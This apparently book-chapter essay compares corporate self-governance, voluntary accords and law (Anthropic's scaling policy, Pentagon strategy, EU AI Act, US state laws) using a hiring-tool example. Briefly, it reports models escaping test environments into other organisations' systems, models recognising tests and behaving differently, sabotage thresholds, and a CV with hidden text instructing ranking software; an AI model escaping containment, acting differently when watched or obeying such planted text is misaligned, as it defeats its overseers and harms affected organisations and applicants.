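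These results are much more encouraging than the experiment on programmers, but they come from one company's research on its own models. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is less hopeful about the field as a whole. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be true, because some methods can work well in new situations while many others do not. A model might treat job applicants fairly in the situations its developer trained it on and less fairly when it uses an unfamiliar hiring system.

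A constitution that works like this involves both ethics and engineering. Deciding what it should contain is a moral task, and no training method can settle whether to count the bus company's shortlist as fair. Engineers then have to get the model to follow the constitution, which requires testing it on cases unlike the training data. Following it reliably in such cases is robustness in the usual engineering sense, applied to moral behaviour. Without robustness, the constitution would have as little effect as a code that nobody enforces, so it is hard to dispute that codes of this kind need it.

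A busy employee can read an ethics code and forget it, and training a model on the code removes that weakness. But the training doesn't make the model answerable to anyone, and it gives more power to whoever writes the code. Thousands of programmers interpret a professional body's published principles in different ways, and some refuse to follow them. If a company trains its principles into a model, the same interpretation can affect every employer that uses the model to choose its staff, and the applicants have no say in it.

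## How organisations oversee their own AI

An ethics code does little if nobody has the job of applying it. Internal oversight gives named people the job of checking an AI system and the power to hold it back. Suppose a company is training a model with extensive knowledge of chemistry. The company decides in advance that if the model could help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, it will not release the model without safeguards that keep ordinary users from getting that help. Testers assess what the model can do, a reviewer examines their findings, and an executive decides whether to release it.

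This process can fail at any point. The threshold may be vague, since "help" could mean correcting one formula or planning the whole job. The testers may underestimate what the model can do because they had only a week with it, while a determined criminal would have a year, or because the model detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. The reviewer may work for the manager who promised customers a launch date. The executive who can stop the release may also have to explain the lost revenue to investors.

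Some organisations also forbid certain uses, such as weapons. They can apply such a rule without measuring a model's abilities, but someone has to notice the forbidden use and turn the customer away.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Frontier safety frameworks are AI companies' written plans for managing the worst risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The current version of Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds and deals only with catastrophes, so it would not cover an unfair hiring tool.

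| Threshold | What a model that crosses it could do | Part of Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Filters on conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for finding weaknesses, security against theft |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need | The same protections for a wider range of requests, and advice to policymakers on detection |
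| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on the models' abilities, behaviour, monitoring and overall risk |
| Automated research | Do the work of large, top research teams, or speed it up dramatically | Logs of all critical AI development, tests of alignment, research into stronger security |

The automated research threshold shows how hard it is to write a threshold that people can apply. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In its example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice that pace, they would make two years of progress in one, for an 81-fold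 gain (9 × 9).

In July, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is crossed only if progress speeds up compared with its earlier pace. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI systems doing research make up the difference. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, but the threshold has not been crossed because the pace has not increased. Anthropic chose this rule to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That is a sensible aim, but someone worried about losing human control of research might draw the line earlier.

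### From evidence to a decision

Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argues through a chain of claims, much like a safety case, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that harm from their known misalignment is likely to be low. Among the report's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which raises McDermid and colleagues' concern that AI advisers may share the flaws of the models they judge.

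Some of the evidence is concrete. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to find ways round its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people to find such weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. Other evidence depends more on judgement. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out an earlier version of the research threshold with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

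Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The company must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. Tests can inform that judgement, but someone has to weigh the risk that a model helps a terrorist against benefits such as faster medical research.

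The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

Outside reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments can embarrass the company, but they cannot stop a release. The policy requires their review only when a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, although the trust can request a review at other times. About once a year, a separate outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

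Employees provide another check. At least 200 of them see the full report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. If the company keeps that promise, this partly addresses Mittelstadt's complaint that people who speak up suffer for it.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did, and the May 2025 version had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

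Anthropic argues, with some force, that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful one will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. But every developer can give the same reason, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic tries to limit this problem with two conditional promises. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all its competitors can make such an argument, it will do the same or delay development until it can. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds.

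GovAI's analysts think it is better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They leave open whether the rewrite will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

By July, Anthropic had made four further, smaller revisions. One gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. Another required the complete risk report to be shared with at least 200 people, instead of all staff with regular clearance, because Anthropic considered some of the information too sensitive to share widely.

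An episode from 2024 shows what can happen when the same organisation writes and applies the rules. Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the delay harmless and extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushing made the tests worse. The change may well have been right, but those who break a rule set by someone else usually cannot relax it themselves. Outsiders know about the lapse only because Anthropic disclosed it, which is to its credit.

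### Scores for voluntary promises

Two studies from 2025 compared companies more systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration, on matters such as testing and security. They used a detailed scoring scheme based on the promises to mark each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

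A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Secrecy makes some sense, since a company that described its defences in full would help thieves, but it also prevents the public from checking whether a company has kept its promises.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the written frameworks of 12 companies, not their conduct, against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, as aviation regulators do, or specified which AI capabilities would lead them to pause development.

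The benchmark is demanding, and a company could write a poor document and still behave carefully. The study also predates the 2026 revisions, but Anthropic's February rewrite probably did not close that gap, because it moved away from fixed commitments to pause.

### Google's pledge and the Pentagon's definition

A company can drop its bans on particular uses of AI as easily as it can change its thresholds. After its employees protested against Project Maven in 2018, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI development. Google now promises human oversight, respect for widely accepted principles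 of international law and human rights, and projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh their foreseeable risks.

Helping a democracy defend itself is not inherently irresponsible, and Google was entitled to change its mind. But the new pledge is harder for outsiders to check, because they would have to know how Google weighs benefits against risks. They could have checked the old one fairly easily by finding out whether Google was building weapons.

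The US government went further and redefined "responsible AI" for its armed forces. On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy signed by its secretary, Pete Hegseth. In a section on replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth banned models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He gave officials 90 days to create benchmarks for objectivity, which would become a main criterion for buying models. He also gave them 180 days to add "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military uses.

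In a speech three days later, Hegseth defined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws governing" the department's activities, Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth added that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

Hegseth sees military AI as a race and wants the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He writes in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo also calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation, among other things. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counts testing among the obstacles, though the wording could also mean removing obstacles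 to testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Instead of running long trials beforehand, the department is to try systems in the field and gather feedback within days.

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the strategy never mentions the department's own ethical principles for AI. "Any lawful use" holds AI to the same legal standard as any other use of force, whereas the department had long preferred to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The strategy does not withdraw that preference, so commanders may interpret it differently or ignore it. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight expects friction with suppliers' safety rules and suggests that companies may need separate products for military and other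 customers.

In February, Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In May, the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

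Hegseth's position has some merit. Most accounts of responsible use include truthfulness and legality, and many people would rather have an elected government than a private company decide what an army may do. A slow approval process can also lead to deaths if the enemy moves faster.

The case also shows that an institution decides what its engineers measure. Suppose a model refuses to select targets unless an officer confirms each one. A laboratory's safety team might score the refusal as a success, while a department that wants models without such limits could score the same result on the same test as a fault.

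### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord each company training and deploying frontier models should have controls that monitor the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

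The accord had no dates until December, when the companies and the administration agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

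The dates make the promises easier to check, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them also falls a month before the standards are due, and the companies will write those standards themselves. An auditor may confirm that weak controls work as designed, just as a verifier can certify that software meets a bad specification. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, similarly objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

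Six countries and ten companies signed the looser Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories, who include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

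### Models that staff do not want to release

Two weeks later, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who described models that were hard to contain or control even in tests. Faisal (2026), summarising the Axios report for the website Paktechstan, wrote that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models.

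OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back models, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Mascellino records four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. Oversight that focuses on the release date can therefore come too late. Anthropic's policy covers internal models, but it allows the company up to 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that one poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models.

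Anonymous sources can't show how widespread the doubts are, and people with strong worries are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, these employees have seen models that the public has not. The report suggests that experts inside a company can reach a conclusion that the company has not yet acted on.

### Can companies judge themselves?

Companies know more than outsiders about how their models were trained, and they can test a model months before anyone else sees it. They can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while few legislatures could pass one law on a technical subject in that time.

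Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that good practice spreads between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Almost every time, he writes, those companies then became more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and the effect is hard to measure from outside. The spread of safety frameworks to 11 other companies is consistent with his claim, though their low scores suggest that companies adopt a framework more readily than they develop a good one.

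A company that can quickly improve its own rules can also quickly weaken a rule it is about to break. The people who judge the safety evidence usually gain from a release, through their salaries, their shares or their standing in the company. Even if they are honest, they may find reassuring evidence more convincing. Boeing's engineers knew more about the 737 MAX than anyone outside the company, but that knowledge did not prevent two fatal crashes.

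Some leading companies agree with their critics on this point. Anthropic writes in its policy that the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei wants legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and auditing. He also wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators would have much of the knowledge that makes self-governance attractive, but they could not replace self-governance without the power to delay a release.

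There is some recent evidence on whether a company will use its own power to stop. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of Anthropic's new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company that sells access to its models has good commercial reasons not to do this, so the pause counts against the cynical view that companies never give anything up for voluntary oversight. However, the pause applies to release, and Amodei still considers a pause in development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's policy also lets its executives resume releases without an outsider agreeing that the safeguards have caught up.

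## How law and technical standards regulate AI

A company must follow the law whether or not it wants to, and a law can give outsiders the power to check the company's work. The most detailed AI law so far is the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024 and amended two years later. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets extensive duties for "high-risk" systems, requires openness about certain others, and leaves the rest alone. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

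### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Under the Act, the supplier whose software shortlists applicants for jobs as bus drivers is a provider and the bus company is a deployer, and each has duties.

The supplier first has to check that its product isn't banned. The Act forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidance extends this to recruitment. The supplier therefore can't offer a feature that scores how keen applicants look on video, however accurate it is.

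The next step is to decide whether the system is high-risk. An annex to the Act lists areas in which AI normally is, including education, policing and employment, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, gives hiring as a key example. A system in one of these areas can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only sorts files into folders. The exemption doesn't cover software that profiles people, as the shortlisting tool does, so the tool is high-risk and its supplier has to meet the requirements below.

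| Requirement | What the supplier must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Data | Use suitable, representative data and examine it for bias | How representative is enough |
| Documentation | Record how the system works and how it meets the requirements, and make it keep logs | Little, since an annex lists the contents |
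| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | How closely a recruiter has to check each result |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | What level is appropriate |

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the Act, requires the supplier to manage risks for as long as the product is in use. The supplier must consider both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a bus company using the shortlisting scores to decide whom to dismiss. It must remove or reduce risks through design where technically feasible, then control those that remain, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training.

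The supplier also has to choose its measures and pass marks before it tests. It might decide that the software may overlook no more than one licence holder in 100, among women as well as men. This stops the supplier from running ten tests and reporting only the one that the software passed.

The hardest decision comes last, when the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges or by what measure, so in practice the supplier judges first. The duty also covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce. If every bus company in a country bought the same hiring software, it could shut a driver with an unusual CV out of the whole trade, and the supplier could argue that its own design can't fix that.

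*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023) favoured amendments to the draft law that tied risk management more clearly to what is reasonable, because they would make the burden more proportionate. But someone would still have to judge what is reasonable.

The Act settles a conflict between fairness and privacy that ethics codes usually leave unresolved. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, but the Act lets the provider of a high-risk system use it to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The provider must also limit access to the information, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. The 2026 amendments gave a similar permission to deployers and to providers of lower-risk systems, but did not require them to look for bias.

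*Article 15* covers the qualities that engineers usually mean by robustness, but splits them into robustness and cybersecurity. It uses robustness to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a CV with its dates in an unfamiliar order. Cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks, such as an applicant hiding white text in a CV that tells the software to rank it first. This includes the small malicious changes to inputs that machine-learning researchers study as a robustness problem. The supplier must also reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible. If the software keeps learning from the drivers it helped to select, for example, it may increasingly select people like them.

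The supplier must state the software's accuracy in the instructions. The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a method for measuring robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

### Checking the supplier's work

For hiring tools, the supplier checks its own compliance. *Article 43* requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, for some biometric systems, but it prescribes "internal control" for employment and most other listed areas. In this procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the supplier verifies that its quality management system meets the Act, examines its technical documents to see whether the product meets the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match those documents. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*,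 a guide for companies, points out that the supplier must have all of this evidence before the assessment begins.

The supplier then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the software and enters it in an EU database. After the sale, the supplier has to monitor the software, report serious incidents and repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the software. The bus company must tell applicants that it is using the software and assign competent people to oversee it. A rejected applicant can ask the company to explain the software's role in the decision.

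National authorities can demand the documents, order corrections, and fine the supplier up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Self-assessment therefore differs from self-regulation because an authority can overrule the result, though it will usually intervene only after the product has been on sale for some time. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

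### New dates for old duties

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and postponed them.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
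| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and fines for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the listed areas, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The omnibus attributes the delay mainly to missing technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. It also clarifies a grace period for older products. If the supplier puts its first copy on the market on 1 December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, it can keep selling identical copies to private bus companies without meeting the high-risk duties. If it made the software for public authorities, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply. Software companies rarely go long without changing a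 product, so the exemption may help them less than it helps machine makers. Its value to them will depend largely on whether authorities treat replacing the underlying model as a significant design change.

The postponement has critics on both sides. Some object that people who want protection from biased software must wait another 16 months for it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes more cosmetic than real because the EU has only gained time. Both criticisms can be right, since a delay neither protects applicants nor clarifies for suppliers what "appropriate" means.

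### How a standard defines "appropriate"

Since 1985, the EU has set essential requirements in law and left the technical detail to private standards organisations. For the AI Act, these are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts a standard at the European Commission's request, and national bodies and other interested parties comment on the draft. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of the finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, has the EU's Official Journal cite it.

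That citation turns a technical document into a harmonised standard with legal effect. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the law presumes that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Suppose a standard required suppliers of hiring software to reformat 1,000 CVs without altering their content, and allowed the shortlisting decision to change in no more than 20 cases. The software could then pass or fail a specific test of "appropriate" robustness. A supplier whose software passed could rely on the presumption, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why. A supplier could also ignore the standard, but would then have to prove by other means that its software was robust enough.

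No such standard for robustness has reached the Official Journal. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, records that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had reported in 2024 that disagreement over what the standards should cover was testing the limits of the committees' procedures.

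In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. A draft that gets a positive response in the consultation can now skip the formal vote, in which case any comments are held for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the standard gained legal effect on 14 October. It covers how a company organises its work, so a supplier that follows it can presume that its procedures meet the Act but can't presume anything about the accuracy or robustness of its software.

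Other drafts went out for comment in May 2026, including CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18229-1* on keeping logs, and *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standard is due in January 2027 and the one on logs in May 2027, which would give suppliers of hiring tools between six and eleven months to apply them before their duties start. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 35 AI standards in development and 18 published, including one on the competence that professional AI ethicists need. But a published standard gives no presumption of conformity until the Official Journal cites it.

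### Who writes the standards

If a test allows 20 changed decisions in 1,000, someone has made a moral choice that 20 is few enough. Critics object that such choices pass from elected politicians to a private committee. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of the standards and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The group wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and make the committee's minutes and working papers public.

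Some facts support the complaint. In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that it holds no record of the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity or affiliation. The Commission sends observers, but they don't draft the standards. It says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the drafters follow the proper procedure and the content complies with the law.

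The Commission defends the arrangement on several grounds. The work needs technical experts, many of whom work in industry, and companies are the main users of the standards. In a survey of the committee, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities. An organisation for small businesses leads the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. Trade unions, consumers and environmental groups also have representatives, partly funded by the EU. Anyone can comment on a draft during the consultation, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a finished standard.

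A majority of experts may have less influence than a minority whose employers pay them to attend every meeting. The Commission's own evaluation found that groups representing society struggle with the length and cost of the process. The survey can't show whether any of the independents advise large companies. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission reply. That finding clears the Commission of mismanaging its role but doesn't establish that the process is a good way to settle moral questions.

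The European Commission considered whether companies could use an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to meet the AI Act's duty on quality management. It rejected the standard because its concept of risk was fundamentally different from the Act's. International management standards generally define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include the danger of losing money or reputation. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A supplier could therefore have followed the international standard conscientiously while spending much of its effort on protecting its own finances and reputation.

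There is also a good argument on principle for using technical standards to fill in the law. A legal duty does little to protect an applicant if nobody can test whether it has been met, and a parliament can't write tests for every kind of software or revise them each year. If the law only said "appropriate", the supplier would decide what that meant, not the voters, and a judge might review the decision years later.

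This shows that law needs engineers, but not that they should choose the acceptable level of harm. Parliaments set the blood-alcohol limit for drivers and leave engineers to make an accurate breathalyser. The AI Act relies on standards bodies for the technical methods but doesn't set the limit on harm. Under Article 41, the Commission may write common specifications in certain circumstances, which would at least leave the choice to a public body. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, though it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

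### Rules for the most capable models

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Developers rely instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

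A developer that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks. For each new model, it must consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, usually with independent outside evaluators, and estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be. It then compares the results with limits it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports all this to the EU's AI Office. It must also make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

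The chapter resembles the companies' voluntary safety frameworks, and the developer still proposes its own limits, but a public authority reads the reasoning and can fine a developer that breaches the Act. Only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity, so following the code doesn't create one. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to give a code general legal force across the EU.

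California and New York rely more on public disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and the legislature amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers with revenue over $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Much the same developers |
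| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer must publish the thresholds it uses to identify such risks and explain how it reduces the risks and protects its models from theft. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before it releases a new model. The law protects employees who report dangers.

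Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework, and the law doesn't require it to be strict. The developer can also revise it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Such a rule would have allowed Anthropic's decision in February to give up its unconditional commitment to pause.

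New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill that banned releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that replaced much of the bill with language close to California's.

Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would let states keep stricter rules. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures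 would take 18 months to start.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to how regulators treat new aircraft. Unlike either state law, it would take the final decision away from the developer, but officials would need a reliable way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

### A hiring law in practice

New York City has enforced a law on hiring software since July 2023, so there is some evidence of how companies respond to such a law. The law, Local Law 144, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must get an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

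The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of different racial and ethnic groups. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If the bus drivers' software shortlists 50% of men and 25% of women because fewer women applicants hold the licence, the impact ratio for women is 25/50, or 0.5. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum, so the bus company could publish 0.5 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The ratio also doesn't measure robustness or accuracy, and the software gets 0.5 even though it recognises every licence holder correctly.

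In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, much as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer has nothing to publish if it doesn't use such software, or if it does but decides that its recruiters keep enough discretion for the software to fall outside the definition. The researchers call this situation null compliance, because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. The law's wording encourages this by letting employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, without having to tell anyone.

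The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls didn't reach the right place. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

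The comparison suggests that a trained reviewer can find problems that the enforcing agency missed. However, the 32 companies are too few to represent all the city's employers, and the auditors did not prove each potential violation. The small number of complaints is also weak evidence that employers behave well, since applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. Neither study measured whether the law made hiring fairer. Together they show that a narrow law was weakly enforced, but they do not show what a stronger law would achieve.

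The EU Act avoids part of this problem. A supplier who claims that a tool in a listed area isn't high-risk must document the reasons, register the tool in the EU database, and show the assessment to an authority on demand. But the EU will also depend on companies to classify and assess their own products, and on national authorities to check them. New York's experience suggests that the number and skill of the officials doing those checks will matter as much as the wording of Article 15.

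### What each side gets right

Supporters of the engineering view say that rules lag behind technology. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's duties for hiring tools will start more than six years later. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so the Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations. Thresholds based on computing power can also become outdated, because better training methods can produce a more dangerous model with less computing power.

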